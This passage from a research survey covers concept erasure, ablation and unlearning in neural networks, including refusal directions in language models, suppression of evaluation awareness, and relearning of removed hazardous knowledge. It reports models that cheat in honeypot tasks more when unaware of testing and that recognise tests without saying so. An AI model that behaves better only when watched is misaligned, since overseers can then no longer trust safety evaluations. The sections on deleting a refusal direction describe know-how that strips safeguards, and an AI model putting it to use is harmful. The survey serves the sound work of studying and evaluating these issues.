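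Krishnan and colleagues also placed linear probes before and after each layer. The probes predicted gender with near-chance accuracy from the erased vectors that entered a layer, but the early layers restored the information almost completely in their output, before the next eraser removed it again. The last two layers did not restore it. In the early layers, gender information was present at nearly every moment of the recording, while in the last few it was concentrated at the beginning and end, which they suggest made it easier to remove.

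Scrubbing therefore removes the linear signal between layers, but a layer can still reconstruct the concept and use it in its own computation. Scrubbing also doesn't guarantee that the final output is independent of gender. Choosing the highest-scoring symbol is not a linear step, and it can reveal an erased concept, as in the four-corner example. Krishnan and colleagues argue that the final step is linear and so discards any nonlinear trace, but their argument doesn't account for this choice.

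### What a null ablation shows

An ablation is null when deleting a direction or component leaves the measured behaviour unchanged. A null result shows that, on the prompts tested, the behaviour doesn't need that part while the rest of the network is intact. That is enough to justify removing a redundant head to make the model smaller, but not to conclude that the model doesn't use the concept. For example, AION-1 used spatial extent, yet barely changed after losing the head that encoded it best.

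An easy check is to probe the later layers while the ablation is in place. If the concept is still readable there, the model may still be using it, and the null result is weak evidence that it isn't. If the probes can't detect the concept, it is more plausible that the model doesn't use it, although a nonlinear trace may remain, and other components may have compensated for what the ablation removed.

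Researchers can also look for backups directly. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes one set of heads, then searches for heads whose removal now has a larger effect than before. The effect grew in 11 of 12 test cases, which covered four kinds of head. Removing the original heads together with their backups leaves fewer paths that can carry the concept, though each additional deletion makes it harder to distinguish the loss of the concept from general damage.

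When possible, changing the concept in the input gives a useful comparison with erasing it. If swapping "she" for "he" changes a model's prediction but deleting a gender direction doesn't, the deletion missed a way that gender affects the prediction. If neither has any effect, and neither does a wider deletion that keeps the model working, there is much stronger evidence that the model doesn't use gender, at least for those inputs and that output.

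## Ablation claims about refusal and evaluation awareness

Safety researchers edit the residual stream of language models to study two behaviours: refusing harmful requests and acting differently during a test. An edit along a single direction can change either behaviour, but this does not show that the edit removed the concept behind the behaviour.

### One direction that stops refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed a refusal direction by taking the difference between a chat model's average representations of harmful and harmless requests. Deleting this direction at every layer made models answer requests they had previously refused, and adding it at one layer made them refuse harmless requests. The researchers inferred that this one direction determines whether a model accepts or refuses.

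This is stronger evidence than a probe could provide, because deleting the direction shows that refusal depends on it, and adding it shows that it can produce refusal. The edit also did little damage to benchmark scores, except on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. But Barez and colleagues warn that other directions might have the same effect.

A toy model shows how many directions can pass the same test. Suppose a harmful request sets two perpendicular coordinates to 3 each, a harmless request leaves both at 0, and the model refuses when their sum exceeds 4. The harmful request gives 6, so the model refuses it. Deleting the first coordinate leaves 3, and the model complies. Deleting the second has the same effect. Deleting a direction at an angle θ between the two axes leaves a sum of

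3 − 3 sin 2θ,

which is never more than 3 for angles from 0 to 90 degrees. So every direction between the axes stops refusal. And if someone deletes only the first coordinate, the second still separates harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly, although the model no longer refuses any of them.

### Cones, and directions that interact

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found regions like this in real models. Instead of subtracting averages, they searched by optimisation for directions that control refusal and have little effect on other answers. They then looked for sets of perpendicular directions b₁ to b_N in which every mixture

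r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero,

also controls refusal. The mixtures form a cone. Wollschläger and colleagues tested 256 random directions from each cone and found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they examined, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as they added dimensions, and this happened sooner in smaller models.

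The toy model has a single rule for refusing, yet it has a cone, so a cone alone doesn't show that refusal has several mechanisms. To find out, Wollschläger and colleagues asked whether the directions work independently. Being perpendicular is not enough. If r and v are perpendicular and v has length one, deleting v from a vector x leaves its component along r unchanged:

r·(x − (v·x)v) = r·x.

This holds only at the point of the edit. Suppose the components along r and v are 1 and 2, and the next layer adds the second to the first. The component along r normally becomes 3, but deleting v beforehand leaves it at 1. In the experiments, deleting either of two perpendicular refusal directions similarly weakened the other in later layers.

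Wollschläger and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions meet it if deleting either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the model's vectors unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that nearly met this criterion and still affected refusal more than random directions did. In Gemma 2 2B, deleting more of these directions together stopped more refusals, and deleting four or more stopped more than deleting the difference-of-means direction did. Deleting several difference-of-means directions from different layers did not produce a similar gain.

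That is good evidence that refusal has more than one route through the network. It is less clear how distinct the routes are, because the search used the same target answers for every direction and enforced independence only at the last token of the prompt. The search may also have missed other directions.

### Recognising harm without refusing

Judging a request harmful is one reason a model might refuse it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that harmfulness and refusal correspond to different directions in a model's representations. Steering along the harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful. Steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgement of the request. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, weakened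 the refusal signal but left the judgement of harm largely intact.

A model that answers a harmful request after an ablation may still represent the request as harmful. The ablation has changed whether the model acts on that judgement. Showing that it also removed the judgement would require a separate test, such as asking the edited model which requests could cause harm.

### Why evaluators suppress awareness

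If a model recognises a safety test and behaves better as a result, the test will understate the risk, so evaluators try to suppress this recognition.

Recognising a test can greatly change how a model behaves. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Claude Fable 5.2 in a honeypot, a task that offers a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The sentence also reveals what the benchmark measures, so the drop may not reflect what happens when a model works out for itself that it is being tested.

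### A model with a known test-only habit

When evaluators suppress a model's evaluation awareness, they normally can't check whether it then behaves as it would outside the test, because nobody knows how it would behave there. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, solved this problem by training a model whose behaviour they knew both during tests and outside them.

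1. They continued the model's training on documents describing it as a model that uses type hints in Python code during evaluation but not in deployment. Type hints are optional notes on what kind of value a variable holds. The documents also described a cue that always means a test.
2. They used expert iteration, a method that trains a model on its own successful outputs, to reinforce type hints in test settings. The finished model wrote more of them in tests than in deployment.
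3. They built a steering vector from the original model, before any of this training, by contrasting prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator".

Adding the vector made the trained model write code as it did in deployment, even when the prompt contained the cue.

This is the best case for suppression because Hua and colleagues could compare the steered behaviour with the deployment behaviour they had trained, which is impossible with an ordinary model. Their choice of type hints as the trained habit also strengthens the case. Type hints have nothing to do with safety, and the original model hadn't yet learned to use them in response to tests, so the vector is unlikely to have acted on them directly. It more probably changed how the model treated the situation, which in turn changed its use of type hints.

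The experiment shows that steering can reveal deployment behaviour during a test, but not how often this works for habits that arise in ordinary training. Hua and colleagues designed their training to mimic a natural process, but documents that explicitly link a habit to evaluation may tie it closely to the concept the vector represents. A model might also learn to respond to a narrower sign of a test that the vector misses. Hua and colleagues also steered the model without erasing anything. The cue was still in the prompt, and other parts of the network could still have represented it.

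### Anthropic's suppression experiments

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* includes experiments that suppress evaluation awareness in honeypots and in longer simulated conversations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a later round in detail. The researchers recorded the model's vectors for pairs of contrasting prompts and subtracted one set from the other. They made four steering vectors:

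- One averaged a variety of system prompts, taken from the work of Hua and colleagues, that describe a test or real use.
- A second used the same system prompts followed by a generic user message.
- A third contrasted an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" with an AI having a conversation.
- The last contrasted a fictional scenario with a real one.

They then steered the model away from the evaluation side of each contrast, at every layer. They used roughly the greatest strength that didn't make the output degenerate, about a tenth of the average vector length in the model's middle layer. As controls, they steered with vectors from pairs unrelated to testing or safety, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

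In Anthropic's automated audits, another AI model tries to draw out misbehaviour and scores the conversation. Only the third vector had a clear effect in these audits, while the other three vectors and the controls had much smaller effects. Steering with the third vector made the model say less often that it was in a test and misbehave moderately more often. Its misbehaviour rate was higher than that of the unsteered Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 but lower than that of Sonnet 4.5. The largest increases were in cooperating with human misuse and following harmful system prompts.

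Three scenarios gave the model a chance to sabotage research, frame someone for a crime or commit blackmail. Misbehaviour stayed near zero under every vector, even when spoken awareness fell substantially. The rates of flattering users and helping to deceive them also stayed near zero. Accuracy on biology questions didn't change significantly, so there was no sign that the model had been underperforming on purpose.

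Anthropic offers two interpretations of the increase in misuse. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in deployment than the tests suggest. Alternatively, the model may recognise misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test. If so, it would also consider this in deployment, and suppressing evaluation awareness would disable a working safeguard.

The vector may also have weakened refusal directly. The increase was largest in the categories where refusing matters most, as one would expect if the vector overlapped with a refusal direction. The train vectors can't rule this out. They show that steering with an arbitrary vector doesn't cause the effect, but a vector unrelated to safety probably wouldn't overlap much with refusal either.

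Anthropic's published summaries differ on how much evaluation awareness affects the behaviour of later models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, an AI investigator with interpretability tools examined each audit conversation, and a judge scored the evidence of evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects awareness to a concrete choice or action. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of the conversations scored 6 or more, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 for Mythos 5.1 and 32 for Opus 5.

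cheema objects that the Mythos card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes behaviour, in either direction or size. The objection seems right to me. A score of 6 covers a model that behaves far better because it suspects a test, and also one that merely words an answer differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

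### When the model stops mentioning the test

A model that mentions being tested less often may be recognising fewer tests, or it may be recognising them without saying so. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, compared Claude Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6. Spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5 to 2.3 per cent for Opus 4.6, which would have suggested an improvement if judged alone. But when testers asked after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, detection rose from 12.5 to 45.5 per cent. Being asked may prompt the recognition, so this second measure doesn't show what the model had noticed earlier.

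Anthropic looked for unspoken awareness in the blackmail scenario using an activation oracle, a copy of a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal vectors. The researchers applied the oracle to 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as showing awareness if any of the oracle's answers suggested awareness of a test. The rate was very high without steering. Steering nearly eliminated spoken awareness and substantially reduced unspoken awareness, though the latter remained fairly high.

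This makes the blackmail result less reassuring. Misbehaviour may have stayed near zero because the model is well behaved, or because it still recognised the test.

The absolute rates are hard to interpret, though, because one positive token out of 50 is enough. If the oracle wrongly reported awareness for 2 per cent of tokens, and its errors were independent, the share of responses counted as aware would be

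1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64 per cent,

even if the model never recognised a test. At 5 per cent it would be 92. Errors within a response probably overlap, which would lower these figures. The drop under steering is better evidence than the level, as long as steering doesn't change how often the oracle makes mistakes.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared internal and verbalized awareness prompt by prompt in six open models. The probes were built from 16 contrasting pairs of the kind Hua and colleagues used. At its best layer, each model's probe separated real user messages from benchmark questions with an AUROC above 0.7. But the probe's score barely predicted whether the model would mention a test in its response. The rank correlation was below 0.19 at every layer of every model, and in four of the six models the highest correlation was no better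 than that of a random direction.

Part of this weak correlation is unavoidable, because the models so rarely mentioned tests. If a share p of responses mentions one, even a probe that ranked all of those responses above all the others would have a rank correlation of only

√(3p(1 − p)).

The judge found at least weak signs of awareness in 6.1 per cent of responses from Olmo3-32B, the highest rate of any model tested, which gives a limit of about 0.41. For Nemotron3-49B, with 0.17 per cent, the limit is about 0.07. The probes may also have detected the style of benchmark questions, which differs from that of ordinary messages whether or not a model infers that it is being tested. The study still gives evaluators reason not to substitute one measure for the other.

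### The same neurons affect awareness and refusal

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* tested the overlap with refusal directly. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by a value that varies with the text. The study identified the neurons whose values differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and the other sentences in the same chain of reasoning, then held each of these neurons at its average value from the other sentences.

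Holding 5,000 neurons in this way reduced spoken awareness from between 12.6 and 51.8 per cent, depending on the model and benchmark, to at most 1.4 per cent. Holding an equal number of random neurons had little effect. In the model QwQ-32B, refusal of harmful requests also became less common. To find out why, the researchers ran the model with no intervention, with the neurons held, and with the neurons held but their usual contribution along a refusal direction restored. On one benchmark of harmful requests, this let them divide the drop in refusals into parts:

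| Possible cause | Share of the drop in refusals |
|---|---|
| The reasoning no longer mentions a test | 4–10% |
| The neurons no longer add to the refusal direction | 48–57% |
| Weaker unspoken awareness, or other internal changes | 39–47% |

The first share is an upper limit, and the true value may be zero. The last share is the most that weaker unspoken awareness could explain in responses that had never mentioned a test. A separate check used questions where the model mentioned no test, with or without the intervention. On these questions, holding 30,000 neurons still lowered refusal from 56.5 to 46.4 per cent, while holding random neurons lowered it to 54.5 per cent.

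About half of the apparent effect of awareness on refusal came from editing refusal itself. An evaluator who took the whole drop in refusal as an estimate of deployment behaviour would overstate how much the model's good conduct depends on being in a test. This problem may be worse with ordinary steering. On the agent benchmark AgentHarm, steering QwQ-32B away from evaluation awareness reduced refusal but only weakly reduced spoken awareness. Holding just 1,000 neurons fixed greatly reduced spoken awareness and left the refusal rate almost unchanged.

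The intervention also lowered the score of a probe for unspoken awareness, even when the text stayed the same. But before the model began to reason, holding 30,000 selected neurons lowered the score by 1.98, and holding random ones lowered it by 1.07. More than half of the 1.98 drop could therefore come from disturbing so many neurons, regardless of which ones. These results come from one model. Its refusal direction may not capture everything that drives refusal, so the true share of the overlap could be higher.

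### A visible mark for unspoken awareness

Studies of unspoken evaluation awareness lack a reliable label for whether the model believes each prompt is an evaluation. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tried to create one in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, where a model organism is a model trained to have a property researchers want to study. The team trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models that add the sign § to their answers whenever they believe they are in an evaluation. They then trained it to keep the sign in its final answer but leave both the sign and any mention of evaluation out of its reasoning.

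The resulting model can recognise a test without mentioning it. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, the original model's reasoning mentioned that the prompt looked like a test question 34.5 per cent of the time. After training, this fell to 17.0 per cent, but the sign appeared in 99.7 per cent of answers. The table shows how often the sign appeared when a system prompt identified the model as a member of the fictional family, and how two further sentences and a steering vector changed this.

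| Prompts | No further change | Told it is an evaluation | Told it is not | Steered towards deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 90.6% |
| TruthfulQA | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.5% | 79.1% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| WildChat (real user messages) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% | 0.9% |

The steering vector, built from the 16 pairs of prompts that Hua and colleagues used, nearly eliminated the sign on harmful requests and user messages. It had much less effect on the knowledge tests, where the model was almost certain to add the sign. Suppression that works on ambiguous prompts may fail on prompts that are unmistakably tests. Plainly telling this model that the conversation was not an evaluation worked far better, though that might not work on a model that treats its prompts as unreliable.

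Donnelly and colleagues then tested whether existing methods could predict the sign from the model's vectors before it appeared. They built the methods on the original model, so none could learn what the sign meant. Across four sets of prompts, the best linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 and the best activation oracle 0.632. The Jacobian lens, which translates a vector from the middle of the network into the words it makes more likely, reached 0.717. On one of the four sets, all three were close to chance. The untrained copy of the model scored 0.580 when given the oracle's questions, so the oracle's training added little.

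The vector that steered the model did not work as a detector, with a median AUROC of 0.485. On WildChat it ranked prompts no better than chance, yet steering with it cut the sign of evaluation awareness from 14.8 to 0.9 per cent. Both results can hold because adding a fixed vector pushes every prompt the same way, whether or not the vector matches the differences between prompts that the model treats as tests and those it doesn't. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a direction that controls awareness will also measure it.

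The sign is an imperfect label. It tends to appear on prompts where the original model mentioned that a question looked like a test, but not on those where it suspected that someone was testing its intentions. The latter suspicion matters most in safety evaluations, and on HarmBench the sign appeared in only 5 per cent of answers. Some of the detectors' failures may also occur because the sign reflects a question's format more than a belief about it. But conspicuous test questions should be easy to detect, so if a method struggles with them, its results are weak evidence that a model no longer recognises a test.

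### A drop from 21 runs, and a drop from almost none

An ablation can visibly reduce a behaviour only if the behaviour is already common. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, studied a common behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B, asking a clarifying question instead of answering. The model did this for 42 of 100 requests that mildly conflicted with its trained values, such as a request to write a message with an unkind premise.

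Using half of the requests, Jalal-Kamali took the difference between the average vectors for these cases and for the rest, then deleted that direction at all 80 layers while the model handled the other half. The number of clarifying questions fell from 21 to 9 in 50 runs. After swapping the halves, it fell from 23 to 5. Deleting a random direction instead left the counts at 19 and 23. The random deletion changed the wording of most responses, even though it barely changed the number of clarifying questions. The directions from the two halves were very similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.82.

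This ablation is convincing, but it doesn't show that the model stopped recognising which requests were unclear, because Jalal-Kamali judged the responses, not what remained in the vectors. A probe on a much smaller, one-billion-parameter model could predict with 72 per cent balanced accuracy which requests the large model would query, compared with 87 per cent for a probe on the large model itself. Much of the signal is therefore probably the ambiguity of the request, which a model can represent in many ways. The habit also survived in 9 and 5 runs.

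Heidari and colleagues found that steering models towards the evaluation side raised the score for spoken awareness of being evaluated by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Steering the other way didn't consistently lower the score, but it had started close to zero, which left little room for a reduction. This null result therefore doesn't show that the steering direction has no role in spoken awareness.

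Small samples make the problem worse. If a model mentions tests in 2 per cent of its responses, a sample of 50 has a 36 per cent chance of containing no mention even without an ablation. Finding none after an ablation would therefore be almost no evidence of whether it worked. At the 42 per cent rate of clarifying questions, the chance of finding none in 50 runs without an ablation would be less than one in a hundred billion.

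## Removing a concept from the weights

A projection such as LEACE edits the vectors a model computes, so anyone with a copy of the model can run the model without the projection. Unlearning changes the weights, the learned numbers that produce those vectors, so there is no separate step to switch off. But someone who has the weights can train them further, so unlearning depends on the last of the four claims, that a short retraining does not bring the concept back.

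### Three kinds of unlearning

The most direct methods lower the probability of unwanted text. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make the training texts more likely, while gradient ascent adjusts them to make a "forget set" of texts less likely. Gradient ascent alone soon ruins the model, so gradient difference adds a "retain set" of texts that the model should still handle well. It minimises −L_forget + αL_retain, where each L is the prediction loss on one set and α sets how much the retain set counts.

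A second kind of method disrupts internal representations. In representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), training pushes the middle-layer vectors for text on the subject to be forgotten towards random ones, and holds the vectors for other text in place. Later layers then receive noise when that subject comes up. Circuit breaking is similar, but makes the new vectors perpendicular to the old ones.

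The third kind edits selected parameters. Researchers locate the knowledge, often with a sparse autoencoder, which splits each representation into many features, only a few of them active at a time. They then change only the weights that produce the features tied to that knowledge. This edit is narrower, but it leaves in place any knowledge the researchers did not locate.

### The relearning test

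To test whether unlearning removed knowledge from a model, researchers train the model briefly on related data and measure how fast the ability returns. Fast recovery suggests that the knowledge was still there only if a model that never had it learns more slowly from the same data.

*Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) shows why it matters to compare an unlearned model with one that never saw the concept. It tested classifiers of handwritten digits that had unlearned one digit. The first test refitted only a classifier's last layer on all ten digits. After this, the original classifier recognised the digit 97.5 per cent of the time, and one that had never seen the digit managed 95.3 per cent. The strokes and loops that distinguish the other nine digits are evidently enough to learn the tenth. A second test used one linear map to translate each classifier's features into the original's. It recovered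 the digit 58.6 per cent of the time from the classifier that had never seen it and between 84 and 97 per cent from six unlearned ones, so those six had kept some information about the digit that the first test could barely detect. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) reports a similar problem with an earlier test, which gave image classifiers between 20 and 89 per cent accuracy on classes they had never seen.

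A model can also pass a retraining test because the retraining was too weak. In one experiment in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026), ten training examples brought an unlearned deceptive behaviour back in about 3 per cent of cases, and twenty-five brought it back in 88 per cent. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that one common training algorithm recovered nothing from any model, regardless of the unlearning method used. A model may also pass because it is too damaged to learn. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), a model treated with the unlearning method RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy, while models whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little.

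### Facts that cannot be guessed from one another

The best comparison for an unlearned model is one trained from scratch without the material, but training a large language model this way is usually too expensive. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) instead retrains an unlearned model on some of the removed facts and tests it on others that can't be inferred from them. If the model also answers correctly about those, they must have been in the weights already.

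Their facts included the years of twentieth-century events and a set of questions about hazardous knowledge. After unlearning all the facts in a set, they retrained Llama 3 8B on four fifths of them, 628 in all, and tested it on the remaining 157. They did this for gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, and reported

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

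For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent with every method. This somewhat overstates how much knowledge survived, because the questions had four options and guessing alone would score 25 per cent. If the original model scored 80 per cent, guessing would give a recovery rate of 31 per cent, and a rate of 88 per cent would mean that the model kept about 83 per cent of the original's margin over guessing.

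Invented birthdays, which the model had been taught for the experiment, were easier to remove. With two of the three methods, the recovery rate, and so accuracy, stayed below 35 per cent. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2 per cent accuracy after the same retraining. Benchmarks that insert knowledge and then remove it may therefore make unlearning look more durable than it is.

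Deeb and Roger also built a case in which they knew the knowledge had survived. They taught the birthdays to the first half of the network's layers, froze that half, and trained only the second half to unlearn them. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell from 98 to 35 per cent, and retraining on other birthdays raised it to 83. The test can still miss knowledge if a method hides each fact in a different place, because recovering one fact may then not recover the others.

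These methods date from 2024, and some newer ones do better. The experiment also shows that ordinary probing can miss knowledge a model still has. Deeb and Roger note that probes on RMU models score poorly even though suitable prompts can still extract the knowledge.

### Reading the persistence in the weights

Nobody can look up where a large model stores a fact. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, used two-layer networks in which this is possible. Each network learned to recognise whether an input satisfied any of several logical clauses, such as "x₆ and x₁₅ and x₁₁ and x₁₀ are all true". After training, certain neurons had large weights on exactly the variables of one clause, so a reader could see whether the clause was still there.

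Kodama and colleagues erased a clause using gradient ascent, task vectors or distillation. The task-vector method trained a copy of the network further on the clause and subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original weights. Distillation trained a new network to imitate the old one on data without the clause. The researchers then retrained each network for up to 60 passes through the data, and counted the clause as revived when the network recognised at least 80 per cent of the inputs that satisfied it. The table gives the share of networks that revived the clause and the median number of passes.

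| Erasure method | Cosine distance from the original weights | Retrained on the erased clause | Retrained on other clauses only | Retrained on all clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000–0.002 | 100%, 7 passes | 46%, 37 passes | 100%, 9 passes |
| Task vector | 0.004–0.017 | 100%, 10 passes | 83%, 14 passes | 100%, 10 passes |
| Distillation | 0.989–1.013 | 100%, 17 passes | 0% | 0% |

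A distance of 0 means that the weights for the clause point in the same direction as before, even if they have all shrunk equally, and 1 means that they are perpendicular. The first two methods suppressed the clause almost without changing its pattern in the weights, and training on unrelated clauses often restored it. The distilled network comes close to the model that never learned the clause, and it took the longest to relearn the clause. It also failed to learn the clause from the full data, possibly because it had arranged its weights around the other clauses, so it may have resisted relearning partly because it had difficulty learning anything new.

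Large models also show signs of suppressing a feature without removing it, as the small network in *Hidden, Not Deleted* did with a large negative bias. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each neuron in a language model raised or lowered the probability of a fact. After unlearning, the neurons that supported the fact had weakened less than the opposing ones had strengthened.

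Yang and colleagues added a penalty that stops the opposition from growing, so that training has to weaken the support. They then retrained Llama 3.2 3B on a tenth of the forgotten facts. Accuracy on the other forgotten facts rose from 0 to 68 per cent when the model had unlearned them by gradient ascent, but only to 15 per cent when it had unlearned them with the penalty. Negative preference optimisation, an existing method, did nearly as well at 18 per cent, so older methods don't all hide facts to the same degree.

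### Image generators: avoiding or destroying

A diffusion model makes a picture from random noise by removing some of the noise at each of many steps, guided by a text prompt. Developers have tried to erase objects, artistic styles and nudity from such models.

In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) tested two well-known erasure methods on ten objects, including a church and a parachute. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) fine-tunes the model away from the object, and Unified Concept Editing (UCE) rewrites the weights that connect words to image content. An image classifier recognised the requested object in 74.9 per cent of the original model's pictures, 0.5 per cent after ESD and 11.2 per cent after UCE. Light fine-tuning that reversed the ESD objective raised recognition to 76.7 per cent for ESD and 48.8 per cent for UCE. Restoring one object took less than seven minutes on one graphics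 card.

Liu and Zhang did not test a model that had never learned the objects, so some of the recovery may be new learning. This is more likely in their second test, in which they fine-tuned the model on example pictures. For the style of Caravaggio, the similarity score was 0.23 originally, 0.10 after ESD and 0.97 after this fine-tuning, which is too far above the original to come from restoration alone.

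Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish two things erasure might do. Under avoidance, the word "church" leads the model to draw something else, though it can still draw churches. Under destruction, the model becomes less likely to produce a church at all, whatever guides it. They tested seven erasure methods on thirteen concepts without further changing the models' weights. In some tests they supplied part of a picture and let the model finish it. In another they added extra noise at each step so the model explored more possible images.

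Concepts erased with ESD and UCE returned under the original prompt, and Lu and colleagues concluded that most methods make the model avoid a concept without removing it. The noise test is better evidence than the test that starts from an unfinished picture of a church, because the picture, unlike random noise, already contains information about churches.

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, looked inside the edited models with sparse autoencoders. Their audit works as follows:

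1. Give the original and edited models pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "cat" and "dog" in the same scene.
2. Find the features that respond to the difference in the original model but respond less in the edited one.
3. Add those features to the edited model's vectors, at the original model's values, while it draws new scenes.
4. Compare the results with those from random features of matching strength.

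Of 78 combinations of concept and method, 67 were suitable for testing. In the audit, a concept counted as recovered if a detector found it at least 20 percentage points more often than with random features and the difference was statistically significant. That happened in 40 of the 67 combinations. The rate was much higher for objects and nudity (26 of 28) than for styles and copyrighted concepts (14 of 39).

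The total of 40 is generous because Shi and colleagues chose the layers to edit in two ways, which gave 22 and 37 recoveries, and counted a combination if either succeeded on the same test scenes. In a new test of cats erased with UCE, with everything fixed in advance, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 pictures (about 15 per cent), compared with none when random features were used. The earlier rate for that combination was 76 per cent.

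The added features also come from the original model, and could produce the concept even when the prompt didn't mention it. Recovery therefore shows that the edited model can still turn a "cat" signal into a picture of a cat, but not that it still contains the signal. Random signals rarely produce the picture. The audit may also fail to recover a style that another method can. For several painters, adding the average difference between the two prompts' vectors worked better.

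### Edits meant to survive retraining

EMBER, a June 2026 method from *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, edits the tokens' starting vectors, which most unlearning methods leave unchanged. If "Hogwarts", "Harry" and "wand" still share a direction in those vectors after a model has unlearned Harry Potter, retraining can use that direction to restore the knowledge in later layers.

EMBER splits these vectors into features, each shared by about 1 per cent of the tokens it analyses, and picks out the features concentrated in the concept's vocabulary. It then subtracts their contribution from the affected tokens:

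new vector = old vector − δ × (sum of the concept features in that vector),

where δ sets the strength. This changes at most 0.14 per cent of a model's vocabulary and leaves the rest of each vector alone. After the erasure of Harry Potter, one model could still describe Prince Harry.

The tests used four-option questions on 18 concepts. Llama 3.1 8B scored 84 per cent before any erasure, and guessing gives 25. Retraining on a few paragraphs about the concept raised accuracy to 70 per cent after RMU, and to 47 per cent when the erasure included EMBER. The best combination, which also deleted concept directions from the MLPs, scored 29 per cent before retraining and 35 after. Replacing the token vectors that EMBER edits with an average vector had much less effect than EMBER alone, so the direction of the edit matters.

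The best combination also lowered accuracy on related subjects, such as other fantasy novels, from 92 to 76 per cent. Its edits apply to English tokens, so the concept may remain accessible in other languages.

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, attribute the failure of unlearning to overlap with ordinary text. They broke down a model's vectors for hazardous biology into directions, ranked by how much the vectors vary along them. The leading directions corresponded to common words and broad topics such as "virus", and only the minor ones to specialised facts. Older unlearning methods put 33 to 41 per cent of their analysed weight change into the top 50 directions, and retraining put 34 per cent there. Editing these shared directions damages general ability, and ordinary retraining tends to reverse the edit because it changes the same directions.

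RepSelect shrinks an update's components along the leading directions before it changes the weights. It multiplies the component along direction i by λ_min/λ_i, where λ_i measures the direction's prominence and λ_min is the smallest value among the 512 directions it treats. The component along a direction ten times as prominent as the least prominent one therefore shrinks to a tenth of its size. Only about 6 per cent of RepSelect's change fell in the top 50 directions.

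Sondej and colleagues compared RepSelect with five older methods on three models and five datasets, and stopped every method at the same small amount of disruption to ordinary text. After ten passes of retraining, RepSelect had lowered the probability of the unwanted answers by 4 to 40 times as much as the best older method. For biology on Llama 3.1 8B, retraining raised the probability from 0.017 to 0.033. Retraining designed to target RepSelect's own directions recovered less than ordinary retraining.

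The ratios look large partly because the older methods achieved almost nothing within that limit. The evidence for RepSelect is much stronger for facts than for tendencies. On text about animal abuse, it lowered the probability of each token by only about 13 per cent after retraining. Sondej and colleagues point out that this reduction compounds, so a 50-token answer becomes about 0.001 times as likely (0.87⁵⁰). But that factor applies to one exact answer, and the model could give a different harmful one.

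*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) also reports durable removal of hazardous biology. Accuracy on the four-option questions was 26 per cent after three passes of retraining, and 36 per cent when the retraining used 60 examples. The method in *BLADE* (2026) scored best on forgetting in the paper's own tests, but the paper reports that retraining still weakens the result.

### Leaving the material out of the training data

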